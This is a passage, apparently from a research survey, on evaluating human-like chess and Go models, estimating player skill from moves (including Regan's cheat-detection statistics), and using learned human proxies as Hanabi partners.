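| Monotonic, Maia | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Monotonic, Maia-2 | 27.6% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Transitional, Maia | 13.3% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
| Transitional, Maia-2 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

Monotonicity is a strict requirement, since one tiny dip is enough to fail. If each of the eight steps between the nine rating levels were a rise with probability q, independently of the others, all eight would be rises with probability q⁸. Maia's 1.4% corresponds to a q of about 0.59, barely above the 0.5 of a coin toss, and Maia-2's 27.5% to about 0.85. So Maia-2's probabilities usually move in the expected direction, while those from neighbouring Maia networks differ largely by chance.

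In one mate-in-one puzzle, the probability Maia-2 assigned to the mating move rose from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move became its first choice at 1500.

It is unclear what percentage a faithful model should score. As the previous section described, Anderson and colleagues found some positions in which stronger players erred more often, so a model that was monotonic there would be wrong. A developer could also reach 100% by building in a small rise at every step, whatever people do. Tang and colleagues say they deliberately encouraged coherence without enforcing it. The test is best at exposing noise between settings, and a high score is weak evidence that the model describes improvement correctly.

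The Maia-2 paper also reports that, on a fixed set of positions, the model's average centipawn loss and blunder rate fall smoothly as its rating rises. This check doesn't compare the figures with those of people at each rating.

Testers should state which ratings they change. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how Maia-2 represents skill, sets both players to the same rating category and changes them together, so its results combine the effect of a stronger player with the much smaller effect of a stronger opponent.

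### The pattern of errors

To study a model's mistakes, the tester samples moves from it in recorded positions, then scores its moves and the people's with the same engine at the same depth. The comparison should cover the whole range of losses, not only the average. It should also break the results down by time left, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the network without a clock in the previous section.

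A model can blunder as often as people do and still choose the wrong blunders. Tang and colleagues grouped the moves people played by quality and compared the probability each model gave them. Every model predicted bad moves less well than good ones. Maia-2 usually gave the played move a higher probability than the 1900 network did, and its advantage was largest for blunders and for errors that lowered the winning chance by 5 to 10 points.

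That is encouraging, but a model that always gave most of its probability to bad moves would do very well on a test of blunders alone. The tester also has to check that the model gave the mistake a low probability in positions where people avoided it.

The difficulty of positions offers another check. For solved endgames, Anderson and colleagues extended blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders, one move deeper to capture how hard a blunder is to recognise. Take the positions that a player's possible blunders lead to, and let n be the total number of replies available to the opponent in them and b the number of those replies that are themselves blunders. Then

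β₁ = b / n

Suppose a player has two possible blunders, each allowing 20 replies. After one, 18 of the replies fail to punish it, and after the other, 4 do. Then β₁ is 22/40, or 0.55. A high value means that few replies punish the mistake, so the player is more likely to overlook the danger. A faithful model's blunder rate should rise with both kinds of blunder potential as much as people's does. The test needs no engine estimates, but it covers only positions with at most six pieces.

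### Thinking time and resignation

Few models predict anything besides moves and results. ALLIE also predicts thinking time, and Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between its predictions and people's actual times, so the predictions explain about half of the variance in those times.

A correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted exactly half of every thinking time would have a correlation of 1 but would play twice as fast as people. ALLIE tends to predict shorter times than people take, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large number of quick moves in blitz. It also predicts a single time for each move, so a program that follows it will take about the same time in similar positions, whereas people sometimes move at once and sometimes stop to think.

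Dziwniel and Lu instead predict a probability for each of 121 one-second intervals. Their network with a clock was wrong by 2.33 seconds on average, and the one without by 3.45 seconds. The prediction also depends on the move. Averaging over the moves a person might play, instead of using the one actually played, increased the error to 2.43 seconds. A program can therefore choose its move first and then decide how long to take over it, which should help with the complaint that ALLIE paused for a long time over forced moves.

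Zhang and colleagues count ALLIE as resigning when it rates resignation above every legal move and predicts an almost certain loss. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned, and in 0.1% of the positions where they played on.

Resignations make up only about 0.5% of the positions in Dziwniel and Lu's test set, so even a small false alarm rate matters. In 100,000 positions there would be 500 resignations, of which ALLIE would match 432. At its false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also resign about 100 times when the person played on, so about 81% of its resignations would be correct. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the true share could be from 74% to 90%. Over a game in which ALLIE makes 35 moves, the same rate gives roughly a 3% chance of resigning too early, although many of these resignations would come only a few moves before the person's own.

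Dziwniel and Lu's network did much worse: 29% of its resignations were correct, and it matched 45% of people's resignations. The two results aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested only blitz games and left out time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu also gave each resignation 20 times the normal weight in training, which inflates the predicted odds by about the same factor. If their program resigns when the predicted chance passes 50%, it resigns at a true chance of about 5%. Raising the threshold might remove many of the false alarms. Any test of resignation should report both percentages, and preferably how they change with the threshold.

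### Whole games and blind tests

Tests on recorded positions never put a model in positions that its own moves created, so it also has to play whole games. Skill calibration error measures the results of those games, but results alone don't show whether the play looks human. A blind test checks this by having people play an opponent without being told what it is and then judge whether it was a person.

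Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a Turing test with 24 players, whose average rating was equivalent to about 1560 in Lichess blitz. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents: a person rated about 1136, the Maia network for 1100-rated players, Stockfish at skill level 4 out of 20, and Stockfish at full strength. The games began from balanced positions after nine moves, and the opponent always took 10 seconds a move so that players could not identify a machine by its speed.

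| Opponent | Games in which the player judged it human |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Maia | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 of 48 (25%) |

The players mistook the real person for a machine in 29% of games, so a human-like program should be compared with the score of real people, not with 100%. Maia came within one game of that score. With 48 games against each opponent, though, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, even assuming that the two games by the same player are independent. A study would need about 330 games against each opponent to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

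Playing strength was also a clue. The players mostly beat the human opponent and Maia and mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish, so anyone who took weak opponents for people and strong ones for machines would have produced similar figures. Eisma and colleagues recommend that future tests match the ratings. The players' comments suggest that they noticed more than strength, because they used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often about the weakened Stockfish. Some took a simple mistake as a sign of a person, while others took it as a sign of a weak engine.

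The fixed 10 seconds removed thinking time from the test and meant the opponent would run out of time after 30 moves. The study also compared Maia with only one person. It therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Maia's moves are hard to distinguish from a weak player's when there are no other clues.

*Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, a Chess.com blog post, describes an informal test in which five people each played three games, one of them against Maia, and then guessed which opponent was the bot. The author reports 73% correct guesses. That fits 11 correct labels out of 15, which would mean that three of the five picked the right game. At least three would do so by chance about a fifth of the time, so the result is little evidence that people can spot Maia. The players' reasons are more useful. One noticed that the bot never resigned. Another noticed that it didn't speed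 up when short of time, although the author was relaying its moves by hand and blamed the slowness on that. Maia also allowed mate in one, which one player considered human and another considered a sign of a machine.

The large study of ALLIE wasn't blind, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a test in which players don't know what they are facing. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people who challenged their bots on Lichess to Maia or Maia-2. Of those who played Maia-2, 41.2% asked for a rematch, compared with 40.3% for Maia. But people may want a rematch for reasons unrelated to human likeness, such as having just won.

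A better blind test would give the program a working clock and the ability to resign, match its rating to the player's, and use many different human opponents at that rating. Right after each game, players would judge whether their opponent was a human or a machine, without knowing how many of the opponents were machines.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Positions from the same game are not independent, since they share the players, the opening and often the plans. Monroe and colleagues give Maia-3's accuracy as 57.1% with a margin of 0.1 points, which is the margin for 884,049 independent positions. These positions came from about 18,000 games, or 49 per game. If success on two positions from the same game has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

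1 + (49 − 1)ρ

With an invented ρ of 0.05, this is 3.4, and the margin is 1.8 times as wide. Maia-3's lead of 1.4 points over ALLIE without search would easily exceed the wider margin. The 0.2 points that ALLIE gained from search are less certain, though comparing two models on the same positions cancels some of the noise.

The usual remedy is to estimate the margin of error by resampling whole games. Dziwniel and Lu did this when comparing their network with Maia-3, but they resampled single positions when measuring the effect of the clock, so the margins for that effect are probably somewhat too narrow. Resampling players would be better still, because a few players supply many of the games.

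Overlap between training and test data inflates scores. Random splits should be made by game, because splitting by position puts neighbouring positions from the same game in both sets. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on games from 2013 to 2023 but excluded December 2019, the month they tested on. Overlap is harder to rule out for general language models. GPT-3.5 did well on ALLIE's test set of games from 2022, but its training data may have included public game records. Public test sets carry the same risk for newer chess models, so their developers have to remove the test games from their training data.

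A score on filtered positions applies only to those positions. Maia-3 scored 2 points lower without its filter, so developers should also report the score on all positions. Averages over rating groups can mislead too. Tang and colleagues give Maia-2's accuracy as 53.25%, which weights three groups of players equally, although the strongest group supplied only 8% of the positions. Weighting every position equally gives 52.8%. The strongest group has 8,181 positions, too few to measure the model's accuracy on that group to within a point.

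| Failure | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Predicts the wrong favourite moves | Accuracy on later games, compared with the ceiling |
| Right favourites, wrong probabilities | Log loss or perplexity |
| Rating setting doesn't correspond to players of that rating | Several settings compared on the same players |
| Erratic changes from one rating to the next | Monotonic and transitional positions |
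| Mistakes of the wrong size, or in the wrong positions | Sampled moves scored by an engine, grouped by difficulty and time left |
| Unnatural pace | Error in seconds, as well as correlation |
| Resigns too early or never | Share of its resignations that are correct, and share of people's that it matches |
| Looks like a machine in play | Blind test against people of the same rating |
| Margin of error too narrow | Resampling of whole games or players |
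| Score inflated by easy positions | Accuracy on all positions as well as the filtered ones |

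## Estimating skill from the moves themselves

Researchers have several ways of estimating a player's skill from moves alone, including the one behind the OGS rank estimates described earlier.

Moves hold more information about skill than results do. Regan (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may consider 50 games a year a lot, and that each result also depends on luck and on the opponent. But 50 games contain well over a thousand decisions.

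Websites could use those decisions to find even opponents for players whose skill is changing. The faster version of Elo in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* compares the centipawn loss of each move with the average loss at the player's current rating. It adds up this evidence from move to move and applies a bonus or penalty to the ordinary Elo rating each time the total reaches a threshold. These corrections fade from game to game, so the adjusted rating cannot drift far from the ordinary one. For example, if one game could add at most 20 points and 80% of the correction carried over to the next game, the gap could never exceed 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 points.

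Chess officials want to estimate skill from moves to catch cheats, since someone who secretly uses an engine makes better moves than expected for their rating. AI developers want to do so to express their program's playing strength as a human rating.

### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

The best-known method comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used an engine to evaluate nearly all the legal moves in each position. Earlier work had evaluated only the move played and the one the engine rated best. The other moves matter because players find the best move far more often when it stands out than when four others are almost as good.

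Their model gives each move a score based on how much worse it is than the best one:

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

In a level position, δᵢ is ln(1 + x) for a move that is x pawns worse than the best. The logarithm shrinks large differences, and Regan and Haworth shrink them further when one side is already ahead. The parameter s, called sensitivity, describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and lower is better. The parameter c, called consistency, describes how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. The probabilities then follow from

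pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

They fitted s and c at every hundred rating points from 1600 to 2700, using games between players with nearly equal ratings. The example below applies the fitted values to an invented level position with three legal moves.

| Move | Worse than the best by | Chance at 2700 | Chance at 1600 |
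|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 67% | 59% |
| Second | 0.1 pawns | 31% | 31% |
| Third | 0.5 pawns | 2% | 10% |

In the real games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 1600 chose the engine's first-choice move 42.9% of the time, and players rated 2700 chose it 56.3% of the time. The fitted values of s at each rating were almost the same for games from the late 1970s, early 1990s and late 2000s, which suggests that over-the-board ratings had not inflated. The engine was a weak standard for judging the strongest players, because at the search depth used it played at only about 2650 to 2700.

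To rate a player, Regan's program finds the values of s and c that best fit that player's moves. These values define a "virtual player", a term from *CSE702 Week 4B*, Regan's course notes at the University at Buffalo. The program then calculates the average error this virtual player would make on a fixed set of 150 games and converts it into a rating, called the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). Because every virtual player faces the same 150 games, someone who happened to face easy positions gets no credit for a low average error.

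### Testing a claimed rating

Cheating cases need a slightly different calculation, because the question is whether the moves are plausible for the rating the player already has. The program takes the s and c typical of that rating, plus 25 points of slack in the player's favour, and predicts how many of the engine's first choices such a player would match. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the comparison as

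z = (M − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where rᵢ is the predicted chance of a match in position i and M is the number of matches.

Suppose a player has a 51% chance of matching the engine's move in each of 300 positions. The expected number of matches is 153, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.51 × 0.49) = 8.7. A player who matches 188 has a z-score of 4.0, about the level at which officials start to act. An honest player would reach that score about once in 32,000 tests. 100,000 tests of honest players would still produce about three false alarms, so officials have to account for how many players they tested.

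Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), officials presume that a player has cheated if the player's z-score is above an official threshold. When FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) came out, Regan's was the only approved method, and a player facing disciplinary proceedings had to rebut the presumption. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes a screening that counts matches and centipawn loss directly, followed by a full test that allows for the difficulty of each position.

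In his course notes, Regan warns against skipping the z-score and just checking whether the IPR is many error bars above the rating. The error bar on an IPR shows how precisely the program measured one small set of games. A test for cheating has to account for how much honest players of the same rating vary from one tournament to the next, which the error bar doesn't measure. The predictions behind the z-score come from hundreds of thousands of positions at each rating level.

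Players with the same rating can also have different styles. A good tactician may have a high c and a poor s, and a positional player the reverse, so a player's natural style could raise the z-score a little. Regan finds that the 25 points of slack usually cover this effect.

Turk and Polson raise a more basic objection, that the z-score ignores which positions the player got right. If a player matches the engine in one of two positions, with predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.2, the z-score is the same whichever one it was. A cheat could therefore use an engine only in the hardest positions, play a little worse elsewhere and keep a normal z-score. They propose a test that checks whether accuracy rises just after positions become difficult. Over matches of up to 60 games, it caught 98% of blatant cheats and 46% of moderate ones, but almost never caught subtle ones. However, all of these games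 were simulated, and the cheats in them followed exactly the pattern the test looks for.

Regan's program partly addresses this. According to the University at Buffalo's *User Guide for IR Chess Statistical Analyzer*, it has an optional setting that gives more weight to difficult positions, with "smart cheaters" in mind. The score then depends on which positions the matches occurred in, but the setting tends to lower the scores of people who cheat on every move.

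### Reading a rating off a human policy

Regan's model sees a position only as a list of engine scores, so two moves that lose half a pawn look the same even if one is a natural mistake and the other is absurd. A human policy can tell them apart, and Bayes' rule turns it into an estimate of skill:

P(r | moves) ∝ P(r) × Π p(mₜ | sₜ, r)

Here P(r) is the probability of rating r before the moves are considered, and the product is taken over the probabilities that the policy, set to r, gave to the moves played.

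Take two candidate ratings, 1200 and 1800, that seem equally likely at first, and three invented positions.

| Move played | Probability at 1200 | Probability at 1800 | Chance that the player is 1800, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious recapture | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51% |
| A quiet defensive move | 0.10 | 0.30 | 76% |
| Taking a poisoned pawn | 0.25 | 0.10 | 56% |

The recapture provides almost no evidence about rating, because nearly everybody plays it. The quiet move is three times as likely from an 1800 player as from a 1200 player, but the mistake offsets most of that difference. Multiplying the probabilities of the three moves gives 0.0225 for 1200 and 0.0285 for 1800. If 1200 had seemed three times as likely as 1800 beforehand, the chance of 1800 would be only 30%, so with few moves the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption.

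The method also takes into account which positions the good moves came in. In the example with match chances of 0.9 and 0.2, finding the easy move and missing the hard one has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Doing the opposite has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Multiplying the probabilities of the moves treats each move as independent evidence, which overstates how much the moves reveal about skill. A tired player tends to play badly all game, so thirty bad moves from one evening are less evidence of low skill than thirty from different days. *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, by Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, shows how much this could matter. It applies Bayes' rule to agents that choose moves according to engine scores, with a single parameter for skill. Among players who all had ratings near 2400, those who won their game were estimated to be stronger on average than those who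 lost, by the equivalent of about 190 rating points.

In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained seven very simple models on Lichess games, one for each range of ratings. Each model predicts a move from the text of the previous four half-moves, without the board position. To classify a game, they picked the model that gave its moves the highest probability. This was right 31.7% of the time using the first 16 half-moves, against 14% for guessing. Using up to 100 half-moves lowered accuracy to 26.8% overall, and from 43% to 15% for the strongest group.

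Using more moves should not make a skill estimate worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it does because beginners are erratic and experts depart from common patterns. A likelier cause is that the method is limited by its policy models, which recognise little beyond openings, so later moves add mostly noise.

### Training a network to judge strength

A third approach trains a network on the task directly. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, built theirs on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting contests. Each competitor has a positive strength λ, and the chance that i beats j is

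P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

With λ = 10^(rating/400), this is the Elo formula for the expected score. The model extends to larger contests, where the chance that i comes first is λᵢ divided by the sum of everyone's strengths.

Chen and colleagues train a network to order ranks by strength from their players' moves. The network gives a score β to a move in a position, and the move's strength is e^β. In each training step they draw seven moves from players of each rank and average the scores. They then adjust the network to push the probability of the correct order towards 1. For example, if three ranks have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The strongest rank comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73, so the probability of the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

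The network was trained on 495,000 games from Fox, a large Go server, in 11 groups from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. To estimate an unknown rank, the estimator averages the scores of the player's moves and picks the rank whose typical score is closest. It was right more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% of the time with 100. A network trained in the ordinary way to predict the rank was right only 49% of the time with 100 games. In chess, with players grouped into eight bands of 200 rating points, the estimator needed 26 games to pass 80%.

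Some of its errors came from how Fox assigns ranks. It did worse than average on 3 dan. New players can choose any rank up to 3 dan, so many players at that rank are stronger than it suggests. It did worst on 8 dan and best on 9 dan, which is the top rank and so also includes professionals and AI programs.

*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) combined this score with the player's average loss according to a strong engine and the likelihood of the player's moves under human policies set to several skill levels. These policies were ten settings of KataGo's Human SL network for Go and the nine Maia networks for chess. A further model, trained on games of known rank, estimated the player's skill from these inputs. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 91.7% in Go and from 79.5% to 86.2% in chess.

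The likelihoods helped much more than the losses in estimating skill. Removing the likelihoods lowered accuracy in Go to 86.4%, while removing the losses did not lower it. The most useful policy is often one set to a rank far below the player's. A 7-dan policy assigns about the same likelihood to the moves of 8-dan and 9-dan players, but a 1-dan policy assigns a clearly lower likelihood to those of 9-dan players.

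All these figures come from a test that is easier than real use, because each set of games mixed many players of the same rank. When Kuboki and colleagues took 15 games from a single player instead, their method's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 63.2% in Go and from 78.1% to 60.4% in chess. One reason is that the habits of different players cancel out in a mixed set. Another is that a mixed set from the 1600–1799 band averages about 1700, so the estimate can be off by almost 100 points and still land in the band. For a single player rated 1610, an estimate 11 points too low falls in the wrong band. Estimates for single players were within one rank or band of the right one about 97% of the time, but in chess that allows errors of more than 200 points.

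### Using the estimate to steer a search

Chen and colleagues also used their estimator to make a program play at a chosen rank. The program runs the usual tree search, but follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · (P − c₁ · d) · √N / (1 + n)

The new term d is the difference in strength between the moves the search finds down that path and the target rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the target is 2-dan, the search therefore penalises moves that are too good for that rank as well as moves that are too bad.

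The first version of the program failed, although its estimator was excellent at identifying players' ranks. At every rank setting from 9 dan down, the program won at most 6% of its games against a 5-dan opponent. Its search considered many moves that people never play, and the estimator had not been trained on such moves, so its scores for them were meaningless. Chen and colleagues then added an extra rank below all the others, made of random legal moves. The new estimator identified ranks no better, but the program's win rate against the same opponent now fell steadily with the rank setting, from 74% at 9 dan to 4% at 3–5 kyu.

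In Go, the repaired program chose the same move as people 51.33% of the time, compared with 42.56% for an earlier method of adjusting strength. The gap is less meaningful than it looks, because the earlier method weakens a program by making it choose more randomly among the moves it has searched, which is bound to lower agreement. Ordinary search with no adjustment agreed with people 50.35% of the time, so the repaired program's advance is that it can vary its strength without matching human moves less often. It is unknown whether its 5-dan setting would play evenly against 5-dan people, because its opponent in these games was the same program.

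### Fooling a rank estimator

A student posted a rank estimator on the OGS forum, in a thread called *How Deep is your Go?*, and Go players found some odd results. The estimator processes each move with KataGo's network. It predicted who would win a game about as well as Glicko-2 did, and better for players with four games or fewer. However, its typical error against players' ratings was about 293 points, while one rank near 1 dan is about 81 points.

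One user tested it with a ladder, a zigzag chase that the fleeing side loses badly unless something on the board helps it escape. Playing out a losing ladder is a classic beginner's mistake. Adding one to the first ten moves of a game raised the estimate from 11.8 kyu to 6.0 kyu, while adding the ladder to a longer opening lowered it from 1.6 dan to 0.9 kyu. The student could not explain these results. A likely reason is that each step of a ladder is a natural reply to the one before, and only someone who reads the chase to its end can see the mistake.

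The same user noticed that people who received four or more handicap stones tended to get higher estimated ranks, sometimes above the user's own estimate of their strength, even in games they lost. The strong position from the extra stones may have inflated the estimates.

Average centipawn loss has a similar weakness because it depends on the games as well as the player. Kuboki and colleagues found that the average loss in chess peaks around the 20th and 70th half-moves, then declines as the outcome becomes clear. Suppose a player loses 50 centipawns a move for 40 moves, then 15 a move for another 40 in a simple endgame. The average is 32.5, but it would have been 50 if the opponent had resigned at move 40. Kuboki and colleagues got better estimates in chess by counting only the first 50 half-moves. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou found that people's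 average error also grows with the advantage either side holds, so a string of one-sided games makes a player look worse.

Counting matches with an engine's first choice can also mislead because the match rate depends on the position as well as the player's skill. A perfect player would match about a fifth of the time when five moves are equally good, while a beginner will match on almost every forced recapture. Regan's model and the human policies both account for this by predicting how often people would match in each position.

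### What "plays at the level of 1900" means for an AI

All of these scales describe people, and a program may not fit anywhere on them. Regan and colleagues found that an engine's errors grow much less than a person's as the score becomes lopsided. Regan's model discounts errors in lopsided positions because people are careless there. A program whose errors grow less would therefore get a higher IPR from one-sided games than from close ones.

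The forum users saw something like this in Go. The estimator ranked KataGo, playing without search, at 6 dan or more, but ranked another program that the user considered stronger at 2.5 dan. The user suspected that the estimator was measuring how much a program plays like KataGo. It also ranked a bot based on Human SL and set to 20 kyu near dan level, though this may have been partly right. KataGo's developer looked at the game and suspected that the bot was always playing its most probable move, which would make it much stronger than 20 kyu.

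Ratings based on game results avoid the question of style, but they depend on how the games are set up. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on language models that play chess and found that only five estimated a rating, each with a different set-up, so their figures cannot be compared with each other or with Lichess ratings. The paper describes rated games against people as the best method, though they are slow to collect and the people who challenge an unknown bot may not be typical players.

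A rating from games against a single engine can put programs in the wrong order. In *CHSM8* (2026), one model got a rating of 1890 from 1,000 games against Stockfish set to 2000. Two others, one of them Otter, got 2021 and 2001 in the same way. By those ratings, the first model should have scored about a third of the points against each of the other two, but it scored 56% and 57.5%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the games among the programs raised the first model's rating to 2006. That rating is a better summary, but it measures performance against other programs, and people are a different pool of opponents.

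Bayes' rule gives a rating estimate even when the moves are unlikely at every rating. If a program plays a move that 1200-rated players choose twice in a thousand games and 1800-rated players four times, the move favours 1800 by two to one, although hardly anyone at either level would play it. The remedy is to check how probable the moves were, as well as which rating fits best. For example, a policy set to 1900 might typically assign a probability of 25% to the moves of real 1900-rated players. If a program's best fit is 1900 but its moves typically get 10%, it is making choices that people at that level rarely make. If its moves typically get 50%, it is probably playing the most popular move every time.

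## Using the models in place of people

A human proxy stands in for people while researchers train or test another system. It can play thousands of games overnight, and every system under test gets the same partner. Researchers mostly use it to compare systems, for example to find which of several programs works best with people. A proxy that predicts people's moves well can still rank the programs in the wrong order, even though ranking them should be easier than predicting moves.

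### What a proxy has to get right

Let H(a) be system a's average score with people, P(a) its average score with the proxy, and e(a) the error P(a) − H(a). For two systems a and b,

P(a) − P(b) = [H(a) − H(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)]

When a model replaces people in a comparison of two systems, an error that is the same for both doesn't change which one scores higher. Suppose system A scores 20 with people and system B scores 17. A clumsy model that lowers every partner's score by 8 points gives 12 and 9, which is the right order. A more lifelike model that is exactly right about A but scores B 4 points too high gives 20 and 21, which is the wrong order.

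The errors are most likely to differ when one of the systems has trained with the proxy. Training rewards whatever raises the score with the proxy, including tricks that would fail with a person.

A proxy that ranks systems in the right order is enough for choosing which ones deserve further testing. To measure how much better one system is than another, the proxy must also reproduce the size of the differences, as Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They replaced people with language models in an experiment outside games. The original participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The experiment had 15 conditions, combining five subjects with three degrees of confidence in the AI's wording.

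One model, Qwen 72B, ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates of reliance were off by 31 percentage points on average. Its differences between subjects were off by 20 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by 5. A rule that gives every subject the human average for each degree of confidence reaches a correlation of 0.94, so a model can score well just by trusting confident answers more than hesitant ones. A model used in place of people can therefore get most of a ranking right and still fail on the comparison that a researcher cares about.

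### Partners in Hanabi

Researchers use human proxies most in cooperative games, because a program that plays well with copies of itself may play badly with people. In Hanabi, a team builds five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. A perfect game scores 25. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of 0.

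Experienced Hanabi players share conventions that give a hint much more meaning than its literal content. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed 9,017 plays by people on hanab.live. For each play, they calculated the chance that the card would fail, given only the literal hints and the cards the player could see. People failed 26 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. A proxy has to share the conventions, or it will misread partners that use them.

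In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for human players for a public contest, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained the proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. All the players in those games followed the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players learn and combine.

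They started with behavioural cloning. The clones predicted people's actions fairly well but often lost whole games, because one odd action could lead them into unfamiliar situations. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the clones by reinforcement learning, in which a policy plays games with itself and adjusts to score more. The quantity they minimised was

(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(clone, proxy)

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and D is the KL divergence between the clone's policy and the proxy's. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. Without the second term, the policies drifted away from human conventions and coordinated badly with both the clones and the finished proxies.

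| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clones: games scoring 0 | 14.6% | 70.9% |
| Proxies: games scoring 0 | 0.07% | 0.27% |
| Clones: average score | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Proxies: average score | 22.8 | 21.0 |
| People in the data: average score | 23.1 | 22.9 |

The finished proxies' scores were much closer to those of the people in the data than the clones' scores were. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. But they predicted people's actions correctly only 63% of the time with two players and about 44% with three, which was 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the clones.

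Reinforcement learning removes any behaviour that loses points, whether it is a fault of the clone or a mistake that people really make. Real players forget and misread hints, but a program that copes well with a forgetful partner gets little credit for it if the proxy seldom forgets. The data may also understate such mistakes. The lowest score was 1 in the two-player games and 2 in the three-player games, so none of the 147,621 games ended in the usual 0 for three wrong plays. The collection probably leaves such games out.

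None of the checks on the proxies involved a person playing with one. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation requires people to play with the proxies, and that researchers should compare that experience with playing with other people.

#### The results of the contest

Entrants may train on 3,079 of the human games, but they never receive the proxies, which the organisers keep on their own server. Each entrant must register the experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games. These restrictions make it hard to train a program to exploit the proxies. Such exploitation is the most dangerous source of unequal errors.

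| Two-player entry | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.4 |
| Partner trained with a varied population of programs | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, given the conventions | 9.9 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning won without any human data. It trains a series of policies, the first of which interprets past actions almost literally, while each later one infers more from them. A best response is a program trained by reinforcement learning to be the ideal partner for one fixed policy. The language model came first in three-player games with a score of 14.6, but it played only 100 games, and off-belief learning did not take part.

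The winner's lead depends heavily on the choice of proxy. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that play Hanabi, with or without a description of the beginners' level of the H-group conventions. They tested programs with the contest's proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which hanab.live's community wrote to follow the conventions by fixed rules. They also trained hybrids, neural networks that learn from self-play while staying close to the moves of such a program.

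| Program | With the contest's proxies | With the rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on a program by GPT-6 Astra | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning beat the program that had the conventions by 1.5 points when paired with the contest's proxies but lost to it by 15 when paired with the rule-based bot, although both stand-ins represent the same community. A likely reason is that the bot always interprets a hint the same way, while the proxies take the game's history into account and can adjust to a partner with other habits. Real players presumably fall somewhere in between. The hybrid did best with both stand-ins, so its lead doesn't depend on which is more realistic, but Chirra and colleagues warn that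 none of these results is evidence of effective coordination with people.

#### Which people the proxy represents

The hanab.live players are also unusually skilled and well coordinated, and Fukushima and colleagues say that the site's games are not a sample of casual play. Of 1,055 recent two-player games that they collected in February 2026, 457 contained plays by a verified bot. The contest's games are older and may include fewer with bot plays.

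An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used a broader group of players. It trained a model to imitate the play in about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The average score in those games was 15.9, more than 7 points below the hanab.live average.

One program, trained as the best response to this clone, scored 23.2 with the clone and 16.7 with 56 real testers. The main program, piKL3, learned with stronger proxies of several skill levels, stayed closer to human play and ran a search before each move. The testers also played with human experts who had over 500 hours of experience. Nobody knew which partner was which, and both programs waited before moving so that their speed would not identify them.

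| Testers (self-described) | Number | With human experts | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
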